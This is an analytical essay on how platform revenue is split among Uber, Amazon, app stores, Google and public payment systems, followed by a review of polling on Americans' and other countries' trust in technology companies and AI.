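In the superstar account, big firms win because they are better. Critics mostly accept that markets have become more concentrated but dispute this explanation. The economist Thomas Philippon thinks that many American giants owe their position to weak competition policy and lobbying. He and Germán Gutiérrez calculated that the leading firms' contribution to productivity growth has fallen by more than a third since 2000, which would be surprising if they were winning on merit. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that listed American firms charged 21% more than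 the cost of producing an extra unit in 1980 and 61% more in 2016, but other economists find a much smaller rise when they count marketing and management as costs. There is also some doubt about how far workers' share of income has fallen. Matthew Smith and colleagues traced roughly a third of the fall in the corporate sector to business owners who had relabelled their own pay as profit, mainly to save tax.

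This literature is weaker evidence about platforms than people often assume. Autor's main data end in 2012, when Walmart mattered far more to American retailing than Amazon did. Labour's share of income also fell furthest in manufacturing. These studies show that a few firms can come to dominate an industry while workers' share falls, but tracing a single payment is a better way to learn who gets the money on a platform.

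### Splitting a fare

In 2016 Peter Cohen, Steven Levitt and three colleagues, one of whom worked for Uber, estimated how much riders in the United States gained from Uber's standard service. They used records of nearly 50 million occasions when somebody opened the app. Uber multiplied its fares at busy times and rounded the multiplier, so a rider whose multiplier was 1.249 was quoted 1.2 times the usual fare, and one whose multiplier was 1.251 was quoted 1.3 times. Riders just either side of a rounding cutoff were otherwise alike, so the researchers could measure the effect of price by comparing how many booked. They estimated that riders got about $1.60 of consumer surplus, the value of a ride beyond its fare, for every dollar they spent, or $6.8 billion in total in 2015.

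If the same ratio held for a £20 ride in London, the ride would be worth £52 to the passenger, who would keep £32 of that. With a take rate (the platform's share of each fare) of 25%, Uber would get £5 and the driver £15. Uber's share would be about a tenth of the total, well above Nordhaus's 2%, but the passenger would still get the largest share. Some of the passengers' surplus came from Uber's investors, who did not intend to subsidise rides indefinitely. The company lost about $30 billion between 2014 and 2022 and made its first annual operating profit in 2023.

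Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied how much of each Uber fare goes to the driver in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. British law lets people demand the data a company holds on them, and 258 Uber drivers shared theirs through Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for gig workers. The data covered 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber at first kept a fixed 20% of each fare, and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers cannot see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

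In the year after the change, Uber's median take rate rose to 29%, according to the Guardian's report of the study, and on some trips Uber kept half the fare. On a £20 fare, the driver gets £16 at the original 20% rate, £15 at 25%, £14.20 at 29% and £10 when Uber keeps half. Passengers were paying more by then, but most drivers earned less per hour after inflation.

Drivers also lost money by waiting. Uber pays them from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger, although the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that working time includes waiting for a request. If a £15 trip takes half an hour and the driver then waits ten minutes for the next one, the driver makes £30 an hour by Uber's definition and £22.50 by the court's. If the pay falls to £14.20 and the wait grows to fifteen minutes, the figures are £28.40 and about £19, before fuel, insurance and the car. Extra drivers cost Uber nothing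 while they wait and make the service quicker for passengers, so Uber has little reason to limit their number.

The drivers were volunteers who had gone to a campaigning group, and they may have been unhappier than most. The researchers compared earnings before and after the change, but other things, such as the number of drivers on the road, could have changed at the same time. Uber says that its take rate has been stable for years when averaged over a week. The trip records, however, came from Uber's own computers. Hourly pay also doesn't measure the value of flexible hours. In a 2019 study of American Uber drivers, M. Keith Chen and colleagues estimated that choosing their hours from one moment to the next gave drivers more than twice the surplus of a less flexible job.

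In February 2019, New York City changed how ride-hailing companies and drivers split fares by requiring the companies to pay drivers a minimum for each trip. The minimum was higher when drivers spent more of their time waiting. Dmitri Koustas, James Parrott and Michael Reich estimated that the rule raised drivers' pay by about 9%.

### What sellers and developers pay

Amazon's sellers give up a larger share than Uber's drivers do. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in 2023, it said that sellers were paying close to half of their revenue in fees. On a $20 kitchen gadget, a typical seller might pay a $3 commission, $5 for Amazon to store, pack and deliver it, and $2 to advertise it in Amazon's search results. The $5 covers work the seller would have to pay for anywhere, but the advertising is harder to defend because it often buys a place near the top that a well-liked product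 once got for free.

The FTC also accuses Amazon of burying the listings of sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere. If that is true, sellers have to build Amazon's fees into their prices on every other website, and people who never shop at Amazon help pay them. Amazon denies breaking the law and says its delivery and advertising services are optional. No court has decided the matter, and according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, the government's monopoly trials against Amazon and Apple were both still to come in September 2026.

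Apple has charged developers 30% on most App Store sales of apps and digital goods since 2008, and small developers 15% since 2021. In 2021 an American judge, ruling on a suit by the games company Epic, found the store's profit margins extraordinarily high but declined to call Apple a monopolist. She ordered Apple to let developers tell customers about cheaper ways to pay. Apple then charged 27% on sales made that way, and in 2025 she held it in contempt. In 2023 a jury found that Google's app store was an illegal monopoly. In 2025 a proposed settlement between Google and Epic included a cap on Google's fees of 9% or 20%.

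In October 2025 a British tribunal decided that a fair fee for Apple to charge for distributing an app would have been 17.5%, so its £3 commission on a £10 app was £1.25 too high. The tribunal thought developers had passed about half of the excess on to customers through higher prices. Apple said it would appeal.

### Where the newspapers' money went

The Pew Research Center estimates that American newspapers earned about $49 billion from advertising in 2005 and less than $10 billion in 2022. Google, which now sells nearly $400 billion of advertising a year worldwide, took some of the money newspapers lost, but people who used to buy newspaper advertisements kept much of the rest.

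Classified advertisements brought in about 40% of newspapers' advertising revenue in 2000. Craigslist let people post most of theirs free. Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu estimated that this saved advertisers $5 billion between 2000 and 2007, and Craigslist earned only a small fraction of that. This fits the pattern Nordhaus described, since the public got nearly all of the gain. But readers lost the reporting on town councils that local papers had paid for with advertisements for flats and used cars.

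Craigslist opened in one city after another, which let Milena Djourelova, Ruben Durante and Gregory Martin use its arrival as a natural experiment. They found that papers that had relied heavily on classifieds cut newsroom staff, particularly those covering politics, and that voters in the areas those papers served became more likely to back the same party in every race. By late 2025 Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism had counted almost 3,500 American papers lost in twenty years, nearly 40% of the total, and 213 counties with no local news source. Many owners of the old papers had held a monopoly in their town and used it to charge advertisers more.

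Google's part in this is clearest in the advertising beside online articles. It runs the software that most publishers use to sell that space, with a 91% share according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*. It also runs the leading exchange where advertisers bid for the space, and keeps 20% of each sale there. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally tied the two together and overcharged publishers. If competition had brought the exchange's fee down to 10%, a newspaper that sold $1 million of space through it would have kept another $100,000, enough to pay a reporter or two. That matters to a small newspaper, but it accounts for little of the $39 billion the industry lost.

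### Google, Meta and the courts

By 2021 Google was paying phone makers, browser companies and mobile networks $26.3 billion a year to make its search engine the default on their products, according to the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). That was almost four times all of its other search costs combined. A large part of the profits from search went to Apple, which asked in 2009 and 2012 for the right to choose another default and keep its share of the revenue, but Google refused. About half of American searches passed through these default contracts, and Google handled nine times as many searches as all its rivals combined. The brief is one side's argument, but these figures come from the trial judge's findings.

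Google says that people use it because they want to. Its own statement, *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026), adds that Apple and Mozilla testified that they chose Google for its quality. An experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues, published in 2025, partly supports each side. When they made American desktop users pick a search engine, Microsoft's Bing gained only about one percentage point. But a third of the Google users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it, and many of those whose default the researchers changed to Bing never changed it back. They estimated that removing all of these obstacles to switching would raise Bing's share by 15 points and be worth only about $6 a year to each user. Advertisers probably lose more, since the court found that Google could charge them more than a competitive price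 for text advertisements.

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. His final judgment of December 2025 makes Google share some of its search data with rivals for six years. Google can keep its Chrome browser and continue paying to be the default search engine, but not through exclusive deals. Mehta worried that a ban on payments would hurt the firms that receive them. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states appealed in February to seek the ban. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, gained $1.3 trillion in market value in the year after Mehta announced his remedies, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026),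 though enthusiasm for its AI was a major reason.

On 2 September 2026 Brinkema also refused to break up Google's advertising business. For six years, Google must make its exchange and publisher software work with competing systems, and its tool for advertisers must not favour its own exchange. The Department of Justice (2026) called the ruling a significant victory. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, thinks the ruling changes very little for Google's monopolies, and notes that the judge rejected nearly all the proposed protections against retaliation.

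Montoya also notes that the government did not seek compensation for publishers, so publishers can recover money only through their own lawsuits. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that Gannett, the Daily Mail and a class of website publishers asked a New York judge in October not to postpone their trial while Google appeals.

The FTC lost its case to make Meta give up Instagram and WhatsApp, which Meta had bought in 2012 and 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had not shown that Meta was a monopolist now, whether or not it had been one before. Americans were spending only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest on videos of the kind that TikTok and YouTube also show. The FTC has appealed. According to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal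 Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*, business groups were urging the appeal court in August 2026 not to revive the case.

American judges have twice found that Google broke the law, but they have not broken up any platform company. In both cases the judges blamed contracts and auction rules that Google's managers had chosen. A search engine can work without exclusive contracts.

### Wikipedia, UPI and Pix

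Comparing similar services under different owners is a better way to learn how much ownership matters. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, spends about $180 million a year, mostly from donations, and serves about 15 billion page views a month. That comes to a tenth of a cent a view. Nobody profits from the readers or ranks articles to keep them reading, a practice that advertising encouraged on social platforms. But the largest cost of an encyclopaedia is writing the articles, which volunteers do. A parcel delivery service would be unlikely to find people willing to work unpaid.

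Payment systems can be compared more closely because they do the same job everywhere. When a shopper uses a credit card, the shop usually pays around 2% of the price to banks and card companies. In 2016 the National Payments Corporation of India, a bank-owned non-profit company, launched the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between accounts at different banks through any participating phone app. In January 2020 the government abolished the fee shops paid on these payments. By August 2025 Indians were making 20 billion UPI payments a month.

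In November 2020 Brazil's central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system, and required every large bank to offer it. Payments are free for individuals. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements reported in 2022 that Pix cost shops 0.22% of a sale on average, compared with 2.2% for credit cards. In 2024 Brazilians made about 63 billion Pix payments, more than they made with credit and debit cards combined.

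These systems still cost money to run. India's government subsidises banks and payment firms, paying about 15 billion rupees ($175 million) for small payments in 2024–25, but the industry says the true cost is several times higher. If the subsidy is too small, firms will spend less on preventing fraud or earn the money elsewhere, for instance by selling loans. Brazil's central bank runs Pix and also regulates its competitors. In June 2020, five months before Pix opened, it suspended WhatsApp's new payment service, and it allowed the service to start only the following year.

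### How much did the business model decide?

In payments, the business model largely determined who benefited. M-Pesa, UPI and Pix all send money from one phone to another in seconds, but Safaricom's shareholders collect fees on M-Pesa, while shops and customers keep nearly all of the benefit from UPI and Pix. The comparison is imperfect because M-Pesa came first, when nobody knew that such a service would work. Pix arrived thirteen years later, in a country where most adults had a smartphone. Farm cooperatives in the 1930s also benefited from coming second, since many of them bought electricity from power stations that private utilities had already built.

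Public ownership did not stop a few firms from dominating. PhonePe, which Walmart controls, and Google Pay together handle more than 80% of UPI payments, though anyone can switch to another app and still pay the same people. In most of the cases above, a firm with that position would have raised its fees, but the government forbids charging shops for ordinary UPI payments. So the technology may favour a few large firms whoever owns the network, while the rules determine how much they can charge.

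Ride-hailing supports the same conclusion. Uber's app did much the same job when the company took 20% of fares, when it took 25%, and now that an algorithm sets its share. New York passed a rule that moved some of the money to drivers. App stores also worked the same way at a 30% commission and at 15%. The evidence is weaker for Amazon, since nobody runs a comparable delivery network on other terms.

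The technology itself caused most of the damage to the news industry. Newspapers lost their classified advertising to Craigslist, which charged most people nothing. If Craigslist had been publicly owned, people selling used cars would still have saved that money, and reporters would still have lost their jobs.

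## Which technologies and which institutions do people distrust?

Americans like some technologies far more than others. Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens what effect several inventions had had on society and on their own lives.

| Technology | Good for society | Good for the respondent's own life |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 77% | 72% |
| The internet | 65% | 72% |
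| Smartphones | 61% | 66% |
| Television | 56% | 55% |
| Artificial intelligence | 29% | 30% |
| Social media | 26% | 35% |

Just over half (53%) thought social media had been bad for society, and 43% thought the same of AI. Far fewer thought that social media (30%) or AI (26%) had been bad for them personally. These answers are consistent, since someone can enjoy Instagram and still believe it has made politics nastier. Similarly, the Pew Research Center found in 2018 that Americans tended to think technology firms benefited them personally more than society.

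People also worry about technologies they like. In the YouGov survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. Yet 62% said technology had been good for their own lives, and only 11% said it had been bad.

The same split appears in the polling company Gallup's yearly ratings of American industries. In 2025, 59% of Americans viewed the computer industry positively, one point behind top-rated farming, according to Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*. The computer industry has had majority approval in nearly every year since 2001. The internet industry has been less consistently popular. Its positive ratings averaged 46% in 2001–2005, and Gallup reported a record 60% in August 2015, but by 2021 its figures were 35% positive and 40% negative.

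### When technology companies lost their good name

In 2010 technology companies were about as popular as small businesses, which Americans like more than almost any other institution. That spring, 68% of Americans told Pew that technology companies were good for the country. Heimlich notes in *Macs Not Goldman Sachs* that more than half agreed even among people over 65.

Since then, Pew has kept asking whether technology companies have a positive or negative effect on the way things are going in the country. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 140 January 2024 Final Topline* (2024), except those in the last column, which leave out people who did not choose a side.

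| Date | How Pew asked | Positive | Negative | Positive, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | Phone | 68% | 18% | 79% |
| February 2012 | Phone | 70% | 18% | 80% |
| Autumn 2015 | Phone | 71% | 17% | 81% |
| July 2019 | Phone | 50% | 33% | 60% |
| July–August 2019 | Online | 58% | 40% | 59% |
| July 2021 | Online | 52% | 46% | 53% |
| October 2022 | Online | 49% | 47% | 51% |
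| January 2024 | Online | 53% | 44% | 55% |

The last column matters because Pew changed its method in 2019. On the phone, 13% of people volunteered that the effect was mixed or that there was none, and 4% had no opinion. Online, respondents could only choose "positive" or "negative" or skip the question, so people with mixed feelings had to pick a side, and both percentages went up. Comparing 71% in 2015 with 53% in 2024 therefore understates the fall. Among people who chose a side, positive views dropped by 26 points, about 21 of them between autumn 2015 and summer 2019. Pew did not ask the question between those dates, so its figures can't show when in that period the drop happened.

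Positive views of tech companies' impact fell similarly among Republicans and Democrats up to 2019, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact*. Republicans' positive views fell further, from 58% in 2019 to 38% in 2021, and recovered to 49% by 2024, while Democrats' stayed at about 58% (Nadeem, 2024, *Small and large businesses, banks, and technology companies*).

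Even after the fall, technology companies were more popular than most big business. In January 2024, 53% of Americans thought technology companies were good for the country, the same share as for colleges and universities. The figure was 37% for banks and 29% for large corporations.

Social media companies are much less popular. In February 2024, 64% of Americans told Pew that social media had a mostly negative effect on the country, and 10% said it had a mostly positive one. The negative share had not changed since 2020, because a fall from 78% to 71% among Republicans offset a rise from 53% to 59% among Democrats (Anderson, 2024, *Americans' Views of Technology Companies*). The share who thought social media companies had too much political power rose from 72% to 78% over the same period.

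### Concern about AI

Pew has asked people every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9%.

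Nearly all of that change happened between 2022 and 2023, when concern rose from 38% to 52%. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The total has hardly moved since, but concern has shifted between age groups. Among adults under 30, it rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%. Older people were once clearly more worried, but young people are now about as worried as everyone else.

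Gallup found a similar change among the young in its yearly survey with Bentley University. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), published in July, reports that 39% of adults said AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier but close to the 40% of 2023. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 30% in 2023 to 47%. The share of all adults who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year, though it was still higher than in 2023 and 2024.

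The polls from autumn 2026 do not all point the same way:

- In September, 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year before, according to Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*.
- Later that month 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, as reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).
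- In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published on 8 October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).
- Opinion of AI improved, however, in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). In September, 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably. In the first days of October it was 46% and 45%.

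Republicans account for much of the October improvement. The share with favourable views rose from 47% to 54% in a month, a few weeks after President Trump held a summit with the heads of AI companies. That brought it back to about its December 2025 level of 55%, so the rise may not be a trend.

### Who is in charge

People seem to doubt AI's benefits less than they distrust those who control it. In the October poll by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, 67% of Americans found the prospect of medical advances from AI appealing, and 68% liked the idea of finding information faster. But more Americans viewed the company leaders Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg unfavourably than favourably, by 56% to 36% for Musk and 53% to 27% for Zuckerberg.

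Most Americans are not familiar with the heads of the newer AI companies. About 65% were not familiar with Sam Altman of OpenAI, and 83% with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Among people who had a view, 37% saw Altman favourably and 33% Amodei, similar to the figures for Musk (39%) and Zuckerberg (34%). So the public doesn't seem to view the newcomers more favourably, although the figure for Amodei is based on less than a fifth of the sample.

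Few Americans trust technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests, according to a Pew survey finding published on 4 December (Ludwig, 2026, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*). When CBS News asked why AI companies encourage people to use AI, big majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers.

Americans trust the government even less than the companies. In February 2026 Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. These figures come from Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*. The parties have swapped places since 2024:

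| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI | 2024 | 70% | 54% | 62% |
| The government to regulate AI | 2026 | 61% | 74% | 67% |
| Companies to develop AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% | 59% |
| Companies to develop AI responsibly | 2026 | 53% | 65% | 59% |

Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second. A Democrat who distrusted federal regulation of AI in 2026 but not in 2024 had probably changed their mind about the regulator rather than regulation itself. The overall figure for companies did not change, but Republicans became more trusting and Democrats less so. Views of technology companies and their leaders have also become partisan.

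Neither party has gained much from distrust of AI. In October, 32% of Americans trusted Democrats more on AI and 23% trusted Trump and the Republicans more, but 44% trusted neither or weren't sure. On immigration, only 20% trusted neither or weren't sure.

People do trust some institutions with technology. In YouGov's winter survey, 74% trusted health care providers at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, 67% trusted banks and 66% trusted schools. Only 22% trusted politicians, fewer than trusted foreign governments (28%). Respondents were much more likely to trust themselves (90%) than "individual people" (57%). The result for banks seems at odds with Pew's finding that most Americans think banks are bad for the country. Perhaps people trust banks to keep their account details safe but also expect to be charged too much.

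Some of this distrust has nothing to do with technology. According to Saad (2026), in *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*, Americans' average confidence in national institutions has been below 30% for five years running. An AI company that was no more and no less trusted than the average institution would still be distrusted by most people. Nor are AI companies at the bottom of the list. Most British people have a negative opinion of them, but they think far worse of tobacco and gambling firms, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

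### Using AI without trusting it

Americans have taken up AI quickly even though they think poorly of it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024, and about a quarter used them every day. The rise may be larger than 16 points, because Pew's 2024 question counted anyone who had ever tried a chatbot, while the 2026 question asked whether people use them. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November.

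Many of these users don't trust AI. In a February 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% trusted it little or not at all, so at least 21% were in both groups. Navigator Research's October figures are similar for regular users. Some 45% of Americans viewed AI unfavourably, and 35% of those people used it regularly, which is about one American in six overall.

People use technologies they distrust when they find them useful, when an employer expects it or when everyone else uses them. In Pew's survey, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work, and 30% of all adults said chatbots made them more productive, while only 5% said chatbots made them less productive. Yet 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. People make the same trade-off when they use a free email account while assuming that the company learns a good deal from it.

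Usage is therefore a poor measure of trust, though companies often cite it as one. Polls are also a poor guide to what people will do. When Gallup conducted its *AI* survey, fewer than a third of Americans used generative AI every week, and 64% said they would avoid using AI in their own lives for as long as possible. By October 2026, 56% were using generative AI weekly, presumably including some who had planned to avoid it.

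In the same Gallup survey, 71% of people who used generative AI daily thought it was just another technological advance, compared with 35% of those who never used it. Most of the rest thought it threatened to harm people and society. People who already like AI are more likely to use it, so the gap doesn't show that using AI makes people more accepting of it, though it might. The best evidence that it might not comes from young adults. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet opinions of AI have worsened most among adults under 30.

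### Nigeria, Singapore and the United States

Americans are unusually pessimistic about social media. In 2022 and 2023 Pew asked people in 27 countries whether social media had been good or bad for democracy in their own country. In 20 of them a majority said good, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Majorities in Most Countries Surveyed Say Social Media Is Good for Democracy*. The share saying good was highest in Nigeria and Mexico, at 77% each, and lowest in the United States, where 34% said good and 64% said bad. More people also said bad than good in the Netherlands and France.

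The most positive answers about social media tended to come from people in emerging economies, roughly where researchers have found the internet's political gains. The match is far from exact, because opinions about social media don't measure its effects. Nigerians may also be comparing social media with what they had before, while Americans may be comparing it with what they had hoped for.

AI divides countries in much the same way. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, includes a survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries by the polling company Ipsos in March and April 2025. Overall, 59% thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% in 2024. Southeast Asians were among the most hopeful, while North Americans and Europeans tended to be more nervous and less excited.

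Ipsos also asked whether people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly:

| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% |
| Indonesia | 76% |
| Mexico | 67% |
| India | 65% |
| Average of all countries surveyed | 54% |
| Germany | 49% |
| Great Britain | 39% |
| Japan | 32% |
| United States | 31% |

A country's wealth does not reliably predict its trust. Singapore is more trusting than the United States even though it is richer, and Hungary, at 33%, is among the distrustful countries despite being much poorer. Opinion also changes within countries. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of Germans who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 12 points. In India, one of the more trusting countries, nervousness about AI rose by 14 points in one year, the largest rise in the survey.

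The samples exaggerate some of these differences. Another survey in the AI Index, of 48,340 people in 47 countries, was conducted online, and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than most Nigerians. Such people are more likely to have an office job in which AI is useful. The researchers say that the differences between countries remain after they adjust for age and education, but they can't adjust for the views of people an online survey doesn't reach. Ipsos's figures for poorer countries may have a similar bias.

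### What a poll can and cannot show

YouGov's respondents are volunteers who signed up to its panel. To make them resemble the population, YouGov gives more weight to groups it has too few of. For example, if a panel has 600 people under 50 and 400 over 50 in a country where the two groups are equal in size, counting each younger answer as 0.83 of a person and each older answer as 1.25 makes 500 of each. Weighting by age doesn't correct for the possibility that people who join online panels like computers more than others their age do, which would matter most in a survey about technology.

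Pew instead recruits by post from a random sample of home addresses and lends a tablet to anyone without the internet. In the February 2024 survey, 91% of the panel members Pew contacted replied, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join or had dropped out. Pew's method is still better because people cannot sign themselves up.

The two methods produce similar results when the questions are similar. In February 2026 Pew found that 16% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40% expected a negative one. In March YouGov (2026) asked about AI's future effects and found that 16% expected them to be positive and 47% negative.

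Question wording affected the results more than polling method did. Days before that March poll, YouGov had found 29% positive about AI's effect on society so far, almost twice the share who were positive about the future in the March poll. Treating the two figures as a trend would wrongly suggest that public opinion collapsed within a fortnight.

Whether a poll offers a middle answer also affects its results. In Gallup's survey, 39% said that AI did more harm than good, but 52% said it did equal amounts of both. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that in March 55% told Quinnipiac University pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. Neither figure is wrong, but the rise is probably more reliable than the level, as long as Quinnipiac asked the same question both times.

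The share of people saying that AI is moving too fast was 63% in Pew's February poll, 71% in YouGov's May poll (YouGov (2026)) and 64% in AP-NORC's October poll. These figures may not show a spring rise in concern that faded by autumn, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while the answers in YouGov's poll add up to 100% without anyone unsure. Leaving out the unsure raises Pew's figure to 75%.

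Polls also differ on how many Americans trust their government to regulate AI. In spring 2025, Ipsos found that 31% trusted it to do so responsibly, while Pew found that 44% trusted it to do so effectively. If Pew had polled every country in the table, the United States might not be last, though it would still be well below Singapore.

What people are judging can also change while the survey question stays the same. "Technology companies" probably made people think of Apple and Microsoft in 2010, and of Facebook and Google as well by 2019. Few Americans had knowingly talked to an AI system before ChatGPT, so the 37% who were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 had something different in mind from the 52% in 2026.

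The largest gap in the evidence is in the early years of each technology. Our World in Data, a research publisher, notes that comparable long-run data on opinions of AI are rare, and for older technologies they hardly exist. Regular national polling began in the United States in the 1930s, decades after the telegraph, the telephone and electric light, so nobody knows whether people in 1880 trusted the telephone company more than people now trust OpenAI. Gallup's ratings of the internet industry start in 2001, when about half of Americans were already online.

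Comparing the 77% for computers with the 29% for AI is risky because Americans have had decades to get used to computers. They might have rated them much lower in 1965, when computers belonged to the government or the bank. AI's rating could rise too. But social media has been around for twenty years, and more Americans still say it is bad for society than say the same of AI.

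## Is the distrust caused by the record of broken promises?

On 15 August 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He was replying to the investor Gavin Baker, who had partly blamed Amodei's own warnings for the backlash, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist*. In a passage that Simon Willison (2026) quoted, Amodei wrote that ordinary people always suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thought the causes of this distrust went back decades and that AI was only the latest case.

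Amodei also conceded that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He expected little from advertising, because most people now find the claim that AI will cure cancer deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. Constantin (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* that Anthropic was then preparing a stock-market listing that its backers expected to value it at $2 trillion, based almost entirely on what its technology would do later. Amodei had reason to favour this explanation for the distrust, since it meant that his warnings were not to blame and that his product could be the remedy, but he could still be right.

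AI had delivered some benefits by late 2026. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening and raised no more false alarms than pairs of radiologists without AI, who found 73.8% (Gommers and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). Google DeepMind's hurricane model forecasts storms three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead (AFP, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

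Amodei did not say what started the crisis of trust. The claim that promoters of earlier technologies caused it by breaking their promises goes beyond what he said.

### Why did the distrust come so late?

In autumn 2015 a large majority of Americans still thought technology companies were good for the country, even though radio had not brought peace, commercial television had not become a school, and the dot-com crash had wiped out many people's savings. If broken promises had been building up distrust for decades, technology companies should have been unpopular long before then. About 25 years ago, eight in ten Americans expected the new millennium to bring "the triumph of science and technology", according to McDowell News' *RARE MOMENT OF UNITY*.

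Attitudes to science and technology in general have changed much less. Miller, Laspra and colleagues (2024), in *Citizen attitudes toward science and technology, 1957–2020*, measured them using 63 years of American surveys and found them relatively stable. NCSES's *Science and Technology*, a US government report, finds that Americans' confidence in scientists has stayed generally high for decades. Amodei may be right that distrust of business and government is old, but for most of that time it did not extend to technology companies.

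The decline after 2015 is the best support for the broken-promise theory. *Techlash?* (2020), a Knight Foundation study with Gallup, says Americans had been overwhelmingly optimistic that new technology would create an informed and engaged society, which is roughly what Gore and Zuckerberg had promised. By 2020 people in both parties thought technology companies had too much power and did more harm than good, and they worried about misinformation, election interference and privacy. So people may have been reacting to one broken promise they had seen for themselves, rather than to the longer record that starts with the telegraph.

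### Who distrusts AI?

Several surveys have looked for traits that go with distrust of AI. In *AI, Social Media, and the Politics of Anti-technology*, the political scientists Jan Zilinsky and Thomas Zeitzoff asked Americans about social media, AI and modern life in general, including whether we have let smartphones "take over our lives". Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 500 dislike social media and 500 dislike AI. If the two opinions were unconnected, about 250 would dislike both. If many more than 250 do, the opinions probably share a cause.

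Zilinsky and Zeitzoff found a shared attitude of this kind across all three subjects. They write in DC Journal that it predicted people's views on breaking up big technology companies and regulating AI better than political party did. We would expect this if people who felt let down by Facebook had become wary of ChatGPT. But lonely people and people with anti-establishment views were also more negative about technology, and either trait could produce the same pattern without any broken promises. Most people saw both benefits and dangers.

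The psychologists Schepman and Rodway (2023), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, came closer to testing Amodei's claim. They found that people who distrusted corporations had more negative attitudes to AI, while people who trusted others in general viewed its benefits more favourably. They suggest that the public may blame AI's drawbacks on companies and credit its benefits to people. Part of this result is unsurprising, because one statement on their scale is that organisations use AI unethically, and people who distrust corporations will tend to agree with it. But distrust of corporations was also linked to attitudes to AI overall, so that overlap probably doesn't explain the whole result.

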